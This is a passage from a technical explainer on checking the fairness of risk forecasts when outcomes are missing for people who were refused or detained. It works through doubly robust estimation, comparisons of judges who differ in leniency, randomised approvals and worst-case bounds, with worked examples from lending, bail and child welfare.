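The correction can be unstable, and in the PSA paper's simulations it was inadequate when there were few false negatives. Suppose 100 people test positive, of whom 60 have the disease, and doctors verify 50 of the 1,000 people who test negative. If one of the 50 has the disease, the corrected estimate is 20 missed cases, which gives a true positive rate of 60 / 80 = 75%. If two have it, the estimated rate is 60%. If none do, it is 100%, although the test may well have missed some cases among the other 950 people. A lender that funded only a few applicants with negative forecasts would have the same problem.

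Often, more than one test result influences who gets verified. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* extends the correction to three screening tests. This correction becomes impractical when decisions depend on dozens of features, because most combinations of features occur in few people or none. The checker has to use statistical models instead.

### Doubly robust estimation

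One model, π(X), estimates the chance that an applicant with features X got a loan. The checker fits a second model, m(X), to past borrowers to estimate the chance that such an applicant would repay. Reweighting uses only π(X), so it fails if that model is wrong. The checker could instead fill in each missing outcome with m(X), but this fails if the repayment model is wrong. A doubly robust estimator combines the two models and gives the right answer in large samples if either is correct.

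The procedure has three steps:

1. Split the data in two. Fit both models on one part and keep the other for the evaluation.
2. For each applicant in the evaluation part, calculate φ = m(X) + (D / π(X)) × (Y − m(X)).
3. Within each group, use φ in place of the outcome:
   - True positive rate = (sum of φ over people with a positive forecast) / (sum of φ over everyone)
   - Positive predictive value = (sum of φ over people with a positive forecast) / (number of people with a positive forecast)

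For a refused applicant, D is 0, so φ is the predicted chance of repayment. For a borrower, φ also includes the prediction's error, scaled up to represent similar people the lender refused. The checker gets the false positive rate by replacing φ with 1 − φ in the formula for the true positive rate. A single person's φ can be above 1 or below 0, so only sums and averages are meaningful.

The credit-history example shows how one model can compensate for the other. Suppose the repayment model wrongly gives everyone a 70% chance of repaying. It then predicts 350 repayers among the 500 people with short histories, and 70 among the 100 of them who got loans. Only 50 of those 100 repaid. Multiplying the shortfall of 20 by 5, since one in five got loans, lowers the estimate from 350 to the correct 250.

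| Repayment model | Funding model | Repayers, long history | Repayers, short history | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong (70% for everyone) | Correct | 375 | 250 | 60% |
| Correct | Wrong (50% for everyone) | 375 | 250 | 60% |
| Wrong (70% for everyone) | Wrong (50% for everyone) | 390 | 310 | 56% |

In practice, both models will be slightly wrong. Ulichney and Coston (2026) show in *Beyond the Training Distribution* that the remaining bias of an estimator of this type depends on the product of the two models' errors. If the funding probabilities are off by a tenth and the repayment predictions by ten percentage points, the estimated base rate is off by at most about one percentage point.

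The method still requires ignorability. If loan officers relied on unrecorded interviews, the estimate is biased however well the checker fits the models.

Coston and colleagues proposed these formulas for cases where the target is Y^0, the outcome without help. The known outcomes then belong to people who received no help, so 1 − D and 1 − π(X) replace D and π(X). Mishler and colleagues used doubly robust estimates to adapt the post-processing method of Hardt and colleagues to Y^0. Their method allows small gaps in error rates and doesn't require access to the forecast's inputs. The features X are included to account for past decisions, so the checker needs to know what the officials knew, even if the forecast doesn't use that information.

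### Three verdicts on the same child welfare models

Coston and colleagues tested the method on more than 30,000 calls to a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, each with over 1,000 features, including the type of allegation and the family's history with public services. The outcome was another report to the hotline within six months. Earlier work had predicted whether the agency would remove the child from home, but that outcome exists only for investigated families, so it can't be used to measure the risk if nobody investigates.

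They trained one model to score the calls using the recorded outcomes of all calls, and a second using only the calls that nobody investigated, so that the second would predict Y^0. They then evaluated both in three ways.

| Evaluation | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Recorded outcomes of all calls | The model trained on all calls is better |
| Only calls that nobody investigated | The two models are equally good |
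| Doubly robust estimate for all calls | The model trained on uninvestigated calls is better |

When an investigation helps a high-risk family, the recorded outcome makes that family look like a false positive, as it did with the tutored pupils. Evaluating only the calls that were not investigated avoids this error, but it leaves out the investigated families, for whom the model trained on all calls did worst.

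A checker who used recorded outcomes would also have rejected the better-calibrated model as unfair. By those outcomes, the model trained on uninvestigated calls was poorly calibrated by race, because the agency was more likely to investigate calls about Black families, which lowered their recorded risk. By the doubly robust estimate, this model was well calibrated for both Black and white families, and the other model underestimated risk for both.

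Y^0 is unknown for investigated families, so Coston and colleagues used social workers' later decisions to remove children from home as outside evidence, reasoning that these children had probably been at high risk from the start. The agency investigated about half of all calls. If it had investigated the half with the highest scores, the model trained on uninvestigated calls would have identified 73% of the cases that ended in removal, compared with just over half for the other model. This supports the doubly robust result, provided that social workers are reasonably good at judging risk.

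### Signs that the assumptions have failed

A checker can partly test overlap by looking at the estimated chances of getting a loan. Chances close to zero produce very large weights and wide confidence intervals. Coston and colleagues suggest dropping cases in which one decision was nearly certain, since officials hardly need a risk score for them, but the results then apply only to the remaining people. If the checker has to drop many more people from one group than from the other, they may no longer be able to answer the original question by comparing the groups.

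A failure of ignorability does not show up in the confidence interval, which reflects only sampling error and can be narrow even if the estimate is badly biased. Coston and colleagues defend ignorability for the hotline by arguing that their data include most of what call screeners see. This kind of argument depends on knowing how officials work, so someone checking ignorability may learn more by interviewing loan officers than by running more statistics.

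Ulichney and Coston simulated what happens when each assumption fails. When an unrecorded factor influenced both whether an outcome was known and what it was, every method they tried became more biased as that influence grew. Their doubly robust estimator was among the best for mild and moderate violations. It stayed unbiased when outcomes became rare for some kinds of people.

Ulichney and Coston address a further problem, in which an institution wants to use a model on a new population for which it has no outcomes. In their hospital data, some diagnoses were known only for patients whose doctors had ordered a particular blood test, and the new hospitals had different mixes of patients. Their estimator of the model's average error gives more weight to tested patients who resemble those in the new hospital. It assumes that patients with the same features face the same risk in both places,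 which also can't be tested directly without outcomes from the new hospital. A checker could estimate this error separately for each group.

### Judges who differ in leniency

Ignorability is doubtful in bail decisions because judges see defendants in person and may notice things that are not in the files. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2021) avoids this assumption by using New York City's assignment of judges to rotating shifts. Soon after arrest, defendants appear before whichever judge is on duty. Judges on comparable shifts therefore see similar defendants, but some release many more than others.

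The positive outcome here is pretrial misconduct if released, meaning the defendant fails to appear in court or is arrested again. If a judge released everyone, the misconduct rate among that judge's defendants would be the rate for all defendants. No judge does this, so the researchers extrapolate from judges who release many defendants. Suppose three judges release 70%, 80% and 90% of defendants, and the misconduct rates among those released are 28%, 30% and 32%. Extending a straight line through these points to a release rate of 100% gives an estimated base rate of 34%.

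To check separation, the researchers need only two such estimates for each group:

- μ, the share of the group who would commit misconduct if released
- ρ, the share who would commit misconduct if released and for whom the algorithm recommends release

The algorithm can score everyone, so the share it recommends for release, r, is known. Among people who would commit misconduct, the share recommended for release is ρ / μ. Among the others, it is (r − ρ) / (1 − μ). Both shares can be calculated from r, ρ and μ without knowing what any particular detained defendant would have done.

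Arnold and colleagues applied this to 595,186 cases before 268 judges between 2008 and 2013. They trained an algorithm on released defendants without using race and set its cutoff so that it recommended release for 73% of defendants, the same share that judges actually released. They estimated μ at 34.6% for white defendants and 43.6% for Black defendants, and ρ at 22.6% and 21.3%. If a positive forecast means a recommendation to detain, the published averages imply roughly these rates:

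| Rate | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 35% | 51% |
| False positive rate | 15% | 17% |
| Positive predictive value | 55% | 70% |
| False omission rate | 29% | 31% |

Arnold and colleagues combine the two separation gaps into one average, weighted by the shares of defendants who would and would not commit misconduct. On average, the algorithm recommended release 7.9 percentage points more often for white defendants than for Black defendants with the same misconduct potential. This is 76% of the raw gap of 10.4 points. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull's 2020 working paper of the same title reported almost the same result, 8 points and 77%.

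Most of the disparity is among people who would commit misconduct. The gap among people who would not was too small to distinguish statistically from zero, so anyone who compared only false positive rates might have found nothing wrong. The predictive values in the table are less certain than the error rates. The estimated misconduct rate for Black defendants has a standard error of 1.6 points, and a change of that size alone would move the 70% predictive value by about five points.

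When the researchers used only released defendants and made no correction, the estimated disparity was just 1.2 points lower. Selective labels therefore had little effect on this estimate. New York judges released nearly three-quarters of defendants, so most outcomes were known. A lender that refuses most applicants should not expect the effect to be so small.

### Testing the judge method

In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022) test the assumption that judges see similar defendants by checking whether defendants' recorded characteristics predict how lenient their judge is. A joint test found no clear relationship for either white (p = 0.30) or Black defendants (p = 0.10). This is reassuring, but the test can't detect differences in unrecorded characteristics.

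The method also assumes that judges affect misconduct only by deciding whom to release. If a strict judge's warning or a high bail payment made released defendants behave better, misconduct rates would differ between judges for reasons unrelated to whom they released. Arnold and colleagues call this assumption "fundamentally untestable" but consider it reasonable because bail judges make only one decision in a case.

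The extrapolation depends on the shape of the curve beyond the most lenient judges.

| Curve | Misconduct rate, white defendants | Misconduct rate, Black defendants | Disparity in judges' own decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 33.8% | 40.0% | 5.4 points |
| Quadratic | 31.9% | 39.4% | 5.4 points |
| Local linear | 34.6% | 43.6% | 4.2 points |

The last column shows the gap between judges' release rates for white and Black defendants with the same misconduct potential. The local linear method, which gives more weight to nearby judges, is the most flexible of the three and produces the smallest gap.

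Arnold and colleagues checked the extrapolation on a quantity they knew for every defendant. They predicted each defendant's misconduct from recorded characteristics, applied the method to the predictions for released defendants, and compared the result with the true average prediction for all defendants. The local linear estimate was close for both groups, although its 95% interval narrowly excluded the true average for white defendants. Actual misconduct could still follow a different curve from predicted misconduct.

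A lender could use this method if it assigned each application to the next available loan officer and the officers differed in leniency. Some officers would need to approve nearly everyone; otherwise, the lender would have to extend the line far beyond the data. The lender could not use the method if a single automated rule decided every case.

### Building a risk score from the same averages

The judge method can also help design a score. In *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (2025), Arnold, Dobbie and Hull start from the fact that a simple score is a weighted sum of features. Suppose Black defendants are 10 percentage points more likely to have a past felony conviction than white defendants with the same misconduct potential, and the score adds 0.2 for such a conviction. This feature then raises Black defendants' scores by an average of 0.02 relative to those of equally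 risky white defendants.

The researchers remove this difference from each feature and then fit a new score to the adjusted features. The adjustment requires only averages and correlations, which they again estimate by extrapolating across judges. The working-paper version, *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (2024), reports that in New York a conventional score was 2.5 percentage points higher for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same misconduct potential. The new score had no such gap, and its mean squared error was 12.1% lower.

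Arnold and colleagues call this a "free lunch", but the gain in accuracy came from correcting for missing outcomes, which on its own reduced the error by about 12.5% and left the racial gap almost unchanged. Removing the gap then made the score slightly less accurate. The method equalises only average scores, so it does not guarantee equal error rates at every cutoff. Because it uses race explicitly, its legal position in the United States is unclear.

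### Approving people at random

The most direct way to learn whether declined applicants would repay is to lend to some of them at random. Under rule P, the lender approves 400 people in group 2, of whom 320 repay, and declines 600. Suppose it lends to 100 of the 600 at random. If 13 repay, the estimated true positive rate is 80%, with a 95% interval from about 73% to 89%. If 30 repay, the estimate is 64%, with an interval from about 58% to 72%. The sample can therefore distinguish two cases in which the original 400 loans have the same repayment records.

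Randomisation makes ignorability true by design, because chance decides which applicants are approved, at rates the lender sets. These rates can differ between applicants. The lender could approve a random 10% of the people just below its cutoff and 2% of those far below it, then count each approved applicant as 10 people in the first group and 50 in the second. This costs less than approving everyone at the same rate, since fewer loans go to the riskiest applicants, but it makes the estimates for those applicants less precise.

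A small random sample can also test the other methods. In the credit-history example, reweighting predicted that half of the 400 refused applicants with short histories would have repaid. If the lender approves 100 of them at random and only 30 repay, the checker knows that the ignorability assumption was wrong.

Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) had the data for a test of this kind in *Fighting Sampling Bias*. Monedo, a company making small loans in Spain, approved 1,967 applications at random, including some it would normally have rejected. Of these loans, 66% went bad, compared with 39% of the loans it had approved in the usual way. The researchers used only the ordinary loan data to estimate how well new credit models would perform, then compared the estimates with the models' performance on the random sample.

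One measure was the share of bad loans among the applicants a model would approve. Estimates based only on past borrowers were typically wrong by 3.6 percentage points, and reweighting reduced the error to 3.2. On two other measures, reweighting made the estimates slightly worse. A doubly robust estimator was wrong by 11.7 points, although the researchers had to adapt it for credit scoring and had 2,409 features to model. Hidden information was probably not the main problem, because Monedo's approval process was fully automated. Poor overlap is a more likely explanation, because an automated cutoff gives applicants below it almost no chance of a loan.

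The best method in the study by Kozodoi and colleagues was wrong by only 1.3 points. It randomly assigned outcomes to rejected applicants, using default probabilities from an existing scorecard, and averaged the results over many repetitions. The study did not compare groups. If the scorecard misestimated one group's risk, the assigned outcomes would repeat that error, and a fairness check based on them could be misleading.

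Approving loans at random costs the lender money. About 1,300 of Monedo's 1,967 random loans went bad, about 530 more than if they had gone bad at the same rate as its ordinary loans. Borrowers who default may also face fees and damaged credit records. Smaller loans would limit the harm, but repaying a small loan is a different outcome from repaying a large one. In criminal justice, a similar experiment would mean releasing people whom a judge considers dangerous, and they could harm others.

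Randomisation is easier to defend when the missing outcomes belong to people whom an institution left alone. The US tax agency, the IRS, audits some returns at random, which supplies the missing outcomes for those returns. According to SIEPR's *IRS disproportionately audits Black taxpayers*, researchers used nearly 72,000 of these audits to study how the agency's selection methods might produce racial disparities. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2025) found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others. The estimate is a range because neither the researchers nor the IRS knew taxpayers' race, which a random audit does not reveal.

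Britain's Department for Work and Pensions compares a fraud model for advance benefit payments with a randomised control group. The department's *Universal Credit Advances Model* reports that in 2024/25 the model was about three times as effective as the random sample at identifying fraud risk. If this means that fraud was three times as common among flagged claims as among all claims, the true positive rate is three times the share of claims flagged. A model that flagged 10% of claims would flag 30% of the fraudulent ones. Repeating the calculation for each group would test equal opportunity, provided the random sample was large enough to estimate each group's fraud rate.

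Even a randomised study can be biased if people don't take part as planned. Some declined applicants may have borrowed elsewhere by the time the lender offers them a loan, and those who still accept may be in greater financial trouble. The lender should therefore report how many people in each group accepted, and compare the recorded features of those who accepted with those of everyone it selected. Similar features would be reassuring but would not prove that the people who accepted were as likely to repay as those who turned the loan down.

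## Setting bounds when the assumptions are in doubt

A lender may be unable to approve applicants at random and unwilling to assume that those it refused would repay as often as similar borrowers. It can still use its recorded outcomes to calculate the range of values each rate could have. Statisticians call this partial identification. The range is often too wide to settle whether a forecast meets a criterion, but it shows how much of a conclusion comes from the data and how much from an assumption.

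### The worst case

Under rule P, 480 of the 600 people approved in group 1 repaid, as did 320 of the 400 approved in group 2. The lender doesn't know how many of the 400 people it declined in group 1, or of the 600 it declined in group 2, would have repaid. Each group's true positive rate is highest if none of its declined applicants would have repaid, and lowest if all of them would have.

| Rate under rule P | Group 1 | Group 2 |
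|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 480/880 to 480/480, or 54.5% to 100% | 320/920 to 320/320, or 34.8% to 100% |
| False positive rate | 120/520 to 120/120, or 23.1% to 100% | 80/680 to 80/80, or 11.8% to 100% |
| Positive predictive value | 80% | 80% |
| False omission rate | 0% to 100% | 0% to 100% |

In *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022), Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy credit such assumption-free bounds to work the economist Charles Manski published in 1989 and 1994. The bounds require only that the repayment records of approved applicants are correct.

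If the applicants are a random sample, the ends of a range also have sampling error. For example, 880 people in group 1 either repaid or were declined, and 480 of them repaid, so the lower end of 54.5% has a margin of error of about three points. Here, the missing outcomes cause far more uncertainty than the sample size, and collecting more applications of the same sort would not narrow the range.

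### Narrowing the range

Few people would believe that all the declined applicants would have repaid, or that none would. Suppose the lender learns from other lenders' experience that between 10% and 50% of the declined applicants in each group would have repaid.

| Rate under rule P, given 10% to 50% | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 70.6% to 92.3% | 51.6% to 84.2% |
| False positive rate | 25.0% to 37.5% | 12.9% to 21.1% |

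The ranges for the true positive rate still overlap, so equal opportunity may or may not hold. Group 1's rate could be anywhere from 14 points below group 2's to 41 points above it. The ranges for the false positive rate do not overlap, so rule P violates separation if the assumption is right.

Assuming a link between the groups can give a narrower range for the gap between them than their separate rates suggest. Suppose the same share of declined applicants would have repaid in both groups, somewhere between 10% and 50%. Group 1's true positive rate is then between 8 and 19 points higher than group 2's, which rules out equal opportunity. But this assumption is much stronger, because rule P already has equal positive predictive values, so assuming equal repayment among declined applicants amounts to assuming that sufficiency holds.

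### Break-even points

The checker can also turn the question around and ask what would have to be true of the declined applicants for a criterion to hold. Let q₁ and q₂ be the shares of declined applicants in groups 1 and 2 who would have repaid. The true positive rates are equal when the number of missed repayers is the same multiple of the number of approved repayers in each group:

400q₁ / 480 = 600q₂ / 320, which gives q₂ = 0.44q₁.

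Equal opportunity therefore holds only if declined applicants in group 2 would repay at 44% of the rate of those in group 1. By the same calculation for non-repayers, false positive rates are equal when q₂ = 0.56 + 0.44q₁.

| If this share of group 1's declined applicants would repay | Share needed in group 2 for equal true positive rates | Share needed in group 2 for equal false positive rates |
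|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.4% | 60.0% |
| 30% | 13.3% | 68.9% |
| 50% | 22.2% | 77.8% |

People who disagree about the missing outcomes can still agree on the break-even point and then debate whether it is plausible. Suppose the lender finds that, among declined applicants who borrowed elsewhere, members of group 2 repaid about 80% as often as members of group 1. That would be evidence against equal opportunity, although applicants who find another lender may not be typical of everyone who was declined.

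### Testing both error rates together

The last two columns of the table are always 56 percentage points apart, so no pair of repayment rates can make both error rates equal across groups. The lender can therefore rule out full separation without assuming anything about the declined applicants, even though the worst-case ranges for each error rate overlap.

To see why, suppose separation did hold, with a true positive rate t and a false positive rate f in both groups. Approved repayers make up 48% of all applicants in group 1. If the lender approves a share t of repayers, then repayers must make up 0.48/t of the group. By the same reasoning, non-repayers make up 0.12/f. Every applicant belongs to one of these two sets, so the shares add up to 1:

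- Group 1: 0.48/t + 0.12/f = 1
- Group 2: 0.32/t + 0.08/f = 1

Multiplying the second equation by 1.5 gives 0.48/t + 0.12/f = 1.5, which contradicts the first. The lender approved 1.5 times as many repayers and 1.5 times as many non-repayers in group 1 as in group 2. If the error rates were equal, group 1 would therefore have 1.5 times as many applicants as group 2, but each group has 1,000.

This result does not depend on the predictive values being exactly equal. With the other three counts unchanged, the equations have a solution with rates between 0 and 100% only if the lender approved at least 157 non-repayers in group 2. Its files show 80, and sampling error is very unlikely to explain a difference that large.

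Under rule S, the lender approved 480 repayers and 80 non-repayers in group 1, and 320 and 120 in group 2. The equations are then

- Group 1: 0.48/t + 0.08/f = 1
- Group 2: 0.32/t + 0.12/f = 1

They have one solution, t = 0.8 and f = 0.2. The lender's files are therefore compatible with separation but do not confirm it. Separation holds only if exactly 120 of the 440 people declined in group 1 and exactly 80 of the 560 declined in group 2 would have repaid. Any other numbers would fit the files equally well but violate separation.

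A court that detains everyone its tool flags can run a similar test on the people it releases. This test replaces t and f with 1 − t and 1 − f, and uses the share of each group that was released and offended and the share that was released and did not offend.

Under rule P, sufficiency holds only if q₁ = q₂, and the files cannot show whether they are equal. Under rule S, sufficiency fails because the positive predictive values are unequal.

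### Limits for each kind of applicant

The assumption that 10% to 50% of declined applicants would repay doesn't use what the lender knows about them. Rambachan and colleagues set limits separately for each kind of applicant. For people with features x, let δ(x) be the rate of positive outcomes among those with unknown outcomes minus the rate among those with known outcomes. Ignorability means δ(x) is zero for every x. In the worst case, δ(x) can take any value that keeps the unknown rate between 0 and 100%. The checker chooses limits on δ(x) between these extremes.

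One option is to limit the ratio of the two rates. In the earlier credit-history example, the lender funded 400 of the 500 applicants with long histories, and 300 of those 400 repaid. It funded 100 of the 500 with short histories, and 50 of those 100 repaid. The forecast was positive for applicants with long histories, and its estimated true positive rate under ignorability was 60%. Suppose instead that loan officers turned away some of the riskier applicants, so that refused applicants would repay at between 0.6 and 1 times the rate of borrowers with the same history.

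| Credit history | Repaid | Refused applicants who would repay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 300 | 45 to 75 | 345 to 375 |
| Short | 50 | 120 to 200 | 170 to 250 |

The true positive rate is highest if as many people as possible with long histories, and as few as possible with short histories, would repay. It is then 375 / (375 + 170) = 69%. The rate is lowest in the opposite case, at 345 / (345 + 250) = 58%.

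With dozens of features, each kind of applicant has its own unknown repayment rate. The true positive rate is a fraction whose numerator and denominator are both weighted sums of these unknowns. Finding its highest and lowest values is a linear-fractional program, which a standard change of variables turns into a linear program that ordinary software can solve. The positive predictive value is easier to bound because its denominator, the number of people with a positive forecast, is fixed. In this example, it is between 345/500 and 375/500, or 69% and 75%.

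The ends of these ranges are estimates too. Rambachan and colleagues provide confidence intervals for measures such as the average squared error of a score. For error rates, they prove that the estimated ends approach the true ones as the sample grows, but this does not by itself give a confidence interval.

### Where the limits can come from

A multiplier such as 0.6 needs some justification, and other data can sometimes give tighter limits. Rambachan and colleagues describe two ways to get them.

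The lender might know whether refused applicants repaid some other debt, such as a credit card. Suppose that 90% of borrowers with certain features repay either both the card and the loan or neither, and the checker assumes the same for refused applicants with those features. If 40% of these applicants repaid their cards, then between 30% and 50% would have repaid the loan, because the two outcomes differ for only 10% of them.

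Differences between decision-makers can also bound the base rate without extrapolation. In the earlier example of three judges with similar defendants, the most lenient judge released 90%, and 32% of those released committed misconduct, which is 28.8% of all that judge's defendants. The 10% who were not released could add anything from zero to 10 percentage points, so the base rate is between 28.8% and 38.8%. The straight-line estimate of 34% falls within this range.

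A base rate from outside the data can be even more informative. If the lender knew that 55% to 65% of group 1's applicants would repay, its true positive rate under rule P would be between 74% (480/650) and 87% (480/550). Byun, Sam and colleagues (2024) use this idea in *Auditing Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* to check who receives a scarce treatment. They examine the share of patients who would die without treatment who receive it, which is the decision's true positive rate measured against Y^0. In their example, 90 of 100 patients would die untreated and 50 receive treatment. At most 10 of the treated patients would have survived anyway, so between 40 and 50 of the 90 at risk received treatment, a rate of 44% to 56%.

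The range can be too wide to be useful if death and treatment are both uncommon. Suppose 300 of 1,000 patients would die and 300 receive treatment. These could be the same people or entirely different ones, so the treatment rate among patients who would die could be anything from zero to 100%. Splitting the patients by age can narrow the range. If 240 of the 300 older patients would die and 240 of the 300 receive treatment, at least 180 must be in both groups, so the overall rate is at least 180/300, or 60%.

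Byun and colleagues estimate the risk of death from records made before the treatment existed, so they must assume that patients with the same features faced the same risk afterwards. When they applied the method to Paxlovid, a drug for COVID-19, they also assumed a limit on how strongly unrecorded factors could have influenced treatment. They found a racial gap that unrecorded factors could explain only if their influence was stronger than that of important recorded ones.

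### The Australian loan study

Rambachan and colleagues tested their framework on 372,346 personal loan applications to Commonwealth Bank of Australia between July 2017 and July 2019. About a third of the applications were funded, and 2.0% of the funded loans defaulted within five months. Default is the positive outcome. The unfunded applications include some where the applicant turned down the bank's offer, perhaps for a better one elsewhere. The bank's records would not show that reason.

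The researchers trained a credit score on funded loans and evaluated it for all applicants. They assumed that unfunded applicants were between 1 and Γ times as likely to default as funded applicants with the same features. They then increased Γ from 1, which is equivalent to ignorability, to see how the conclusions changed.

They compared the score's mean squared error and area under the ROC curve (AUC) for applicants below and above the median income. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen defaulter has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen non-defaulter.

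| Measure | Below median income | Above median income |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error, Γ = 1 | 0.169 | 0.136 |
| AUC, Γ = 1 | 0.616 | 0.603 |
| AUC, Γ = 1.25 | 0.581 to 0.654 | 0.567 to 0.653 |

At Γ = 1, the mean squared error was about 24% larger for lower-income applicants. The two groups' ranges did not overlap until Γ reached 1.69, which the researchers call the breakdown level. To argue that the score might be equally accurate for both groups, the bank would have to believe that some unfunded applicants were at least 1.69 times as likely to default as similar funded ones. Even then, the score would be equally accurate only if the missing defaults were distributed between the groups in a particular way. The AUC was almost the same for both groups even at Γ = 1.

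This evidence about accuracy does not establish whether the score satisfies separation, because two groups can have the same AUC but different error rates at the bank's cutoff. The squared errors are also surprisingly large for loans that default 2% of the time, since giving everyone a score of 2% would produce a squared error of only about 0.02. The breakdown level may therefore depend on how the researchers built this score.

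The choice of Γ would also affect who gets a loan. The researchers built a more cautious score that allowed for unfunded applicants being up to twice as likely to default. If the bank funded only the third of applicants with the lowest predicted risk, switching to this score would change the decision for 10.1% of all applications.

### Limiting the error from predicted outcomes

Many lenders fill in missing outcomes with a model's predictions (imputation). In *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi and colleagues work out how far this can distort a fairness check, depending on how wrong the predictions are and how many people in each group have missing outcomes.

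Suppose rule P satisfies equal opportunity, with a true positive rate of 80% in both groups, and the model overestimates repayment among declined applicants by 10 percentage points in each group. The estimated number of repayers is then too high by 40 in group 1 and by 60 in group 2, so the estimated true positive rates are 480/640 = 75% and 320/460 = 69.6%. These differ by more than five points, although the true rates are equal, because the model makes the same average error in both groups but the lender declined more people in group 2.

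Let b be the number of extra repayers as a share of all the repayers the lender counts after imputation. The relationship is

apparent true positive rate = actual true positive rate × (1 − b).

In the example, b is 40/640 = 6.25% for group 1 and 60/460 = 13% for group 2. Valdrighi and colleagues prove that the actual gap is at most ω if the apparent gap and the difference between the two values of b are each at most (1 − v) × ω/2, where v is the larger value of b. With a tolerance ω of five points, each must be at most about 2.2 points. The example fails this test even though its actual gap is zero, because the condition is sufficient for fairness but not necessary.

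The lender can't calculate b directly because it doesn't know the rejected applicants' outcomes. Valdrighi and colleagues replace b with an upper limit. They reweight the model's errors on previously accepted applicants and add an allowance, which is larger when accepted and rejected applicants differ more or when fewer applicants were accepted. The limit requires ignorability and overlap, so it protects only against a poor prediction model. The allowance also includes an unspecified constant, so the result is more useful for designing a lending policy than for certifying one.

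They used it to train such a policy in a simulation of repeated lending. Four algorithms that relied on accepted applicants' outcomes had average gaps in true positive rates of 30 to 41 points. The new algorithm's gap was 3 points, compared with 5 for an algorithm with access to every outcome. However, the new algorithm made less money than the one trained only for profit, finishing with about 1,246 units rather than 1,625 after starting with 1,000. In a school admissions simulation with a different fairness measure, no algorithm reached the target of 5 points.

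### Finding a better rule despite missing outcomes

Bounds can also help show whether a lender could replace its rule with one that is both fairer and more accurate, which matters in US discrimination law. In their 2026 paper on algorithmic frontiers, Liu and colleagues define a fairness-accuracy frontier. A rule is on the frontier if no other rule improves fairness or any group's accuracy without making another of these worse. When outcomes are missing, the lender does not know how accurate its current rule or the alternatives are.

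They fill in the missing outcomes in the way that most favours the current rule, by assuming it is right about everyone whose outcome is unknown. Suppose the rule declines 100 applicants of a certain kind, but loan officers had funded 70 of them, of whom 60 repaid. The other 30 are assumed to default. Declining all 100 is then wrong about 60 people and approving them all is wrong about 40, so approving them is more accurate whatever the 30 would really have done. If officers had funded only 40, of whom 30 repaid, the same assumption would make declining wrong about 30 people and approving wrong about 70, so the lender could not be sure which was better.

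Liu and colleagues prove that if the current rule is off the frontier even in this favourable case, a single alternative rule makes fewer errors in both groups and is at least as fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. They also show how to construct it.

This result defines fairness as equal shares of favourable decisions across groups, which can be measured without outcomes, and it does not cover separation or sufficiency. It also requires some recorded repayments and some recorded defaults for every kind of applicant, which rules out a lender that has always followed a strict cutoff. Liu and colleagues are still developing the statistical test needed to apply the result to a sample. Their existing test assumes ignorability and overlap, and it allows other measures of fairness. These measures are averages over a whole group, such as the share of the group that the lender wrongly refuses,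 so they do not directly include the true positive rate.

### How to report the result

A single added assumption can make a wide range look like a precise finding. In *The Fragility of Fairness*, Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024) repeated the earlier analysis of hidden reoffenders in the COMPAS data, then also assumed that, among people of the same group who had reoffended, arrest was unrelated to the risk label. The range for the false negative rate shrank to a single number. Closer supervision of people with a high-risk label would make that assumption false, and an analyst could not detect this from the result. Fawkes and colleagues therefore advise starting with as few assumptions as possible and adding others one at a time.

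They also tested forecasts on 14 datasets that fairness researchers often use, to see how large the gap between groups could be if the data contained a small amount of bias. Equal approval rates were the most robust criterion, and equal predictive values the least. Rule P is an exception to this ranking because only declined applicants' outcomes are missing, which does not affect the positive predictive value. Problems can also compound, as in one income dataset where up to 5% of outcomes were mismeasured and up to 5% of people were missing, and the worst-case gap in error rates reached its maximum possible value.

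For rule P, a report on equal opportunity could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Criterion | Equal opportunity: equal true positive rates |
| Target outcome | No payment 90 or more days late within 24 months, if granted $10,000 at the standard rate |
| Population | All 1,000 applicants in each group |
| Outcomes missing | 40% of group 1 and 60% of group 2, all of them declined applicants |
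| Range with no assumption | 54.5% to 100% in group 1; 34.8% to 100% in group 2 |
| Added assumption | In each group, 10% to 50% of declined applicants would repay, based on other lenders' experience |
| Range with the assumption | 70.6% to 92.3% in group 1; 51.6% to 84.2% in group 2 |
| Break-even point | Group 2's declined applicants would repay at 44% of the rate of group 1's |
| Finding | Equal opportunity is undetermined; full separation fails without any added assumption |

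The share of missing outcomes should appear separately for each group, since an overall figure of 50% would hide the difference here. A lender that has set a tolerance should compare the whole range of possible gaps with it. If the tolerance is five points and the gap could be anywhere from 14 points in group 2's favour to 41 in group 1's, the lender can't conclude either that it has met the tolerance or that it has exceeded it. The source of the assumed 10% and 50% should appear beside them, so that a reader with better evidence about declined applicants can replace them and recalculate the range.
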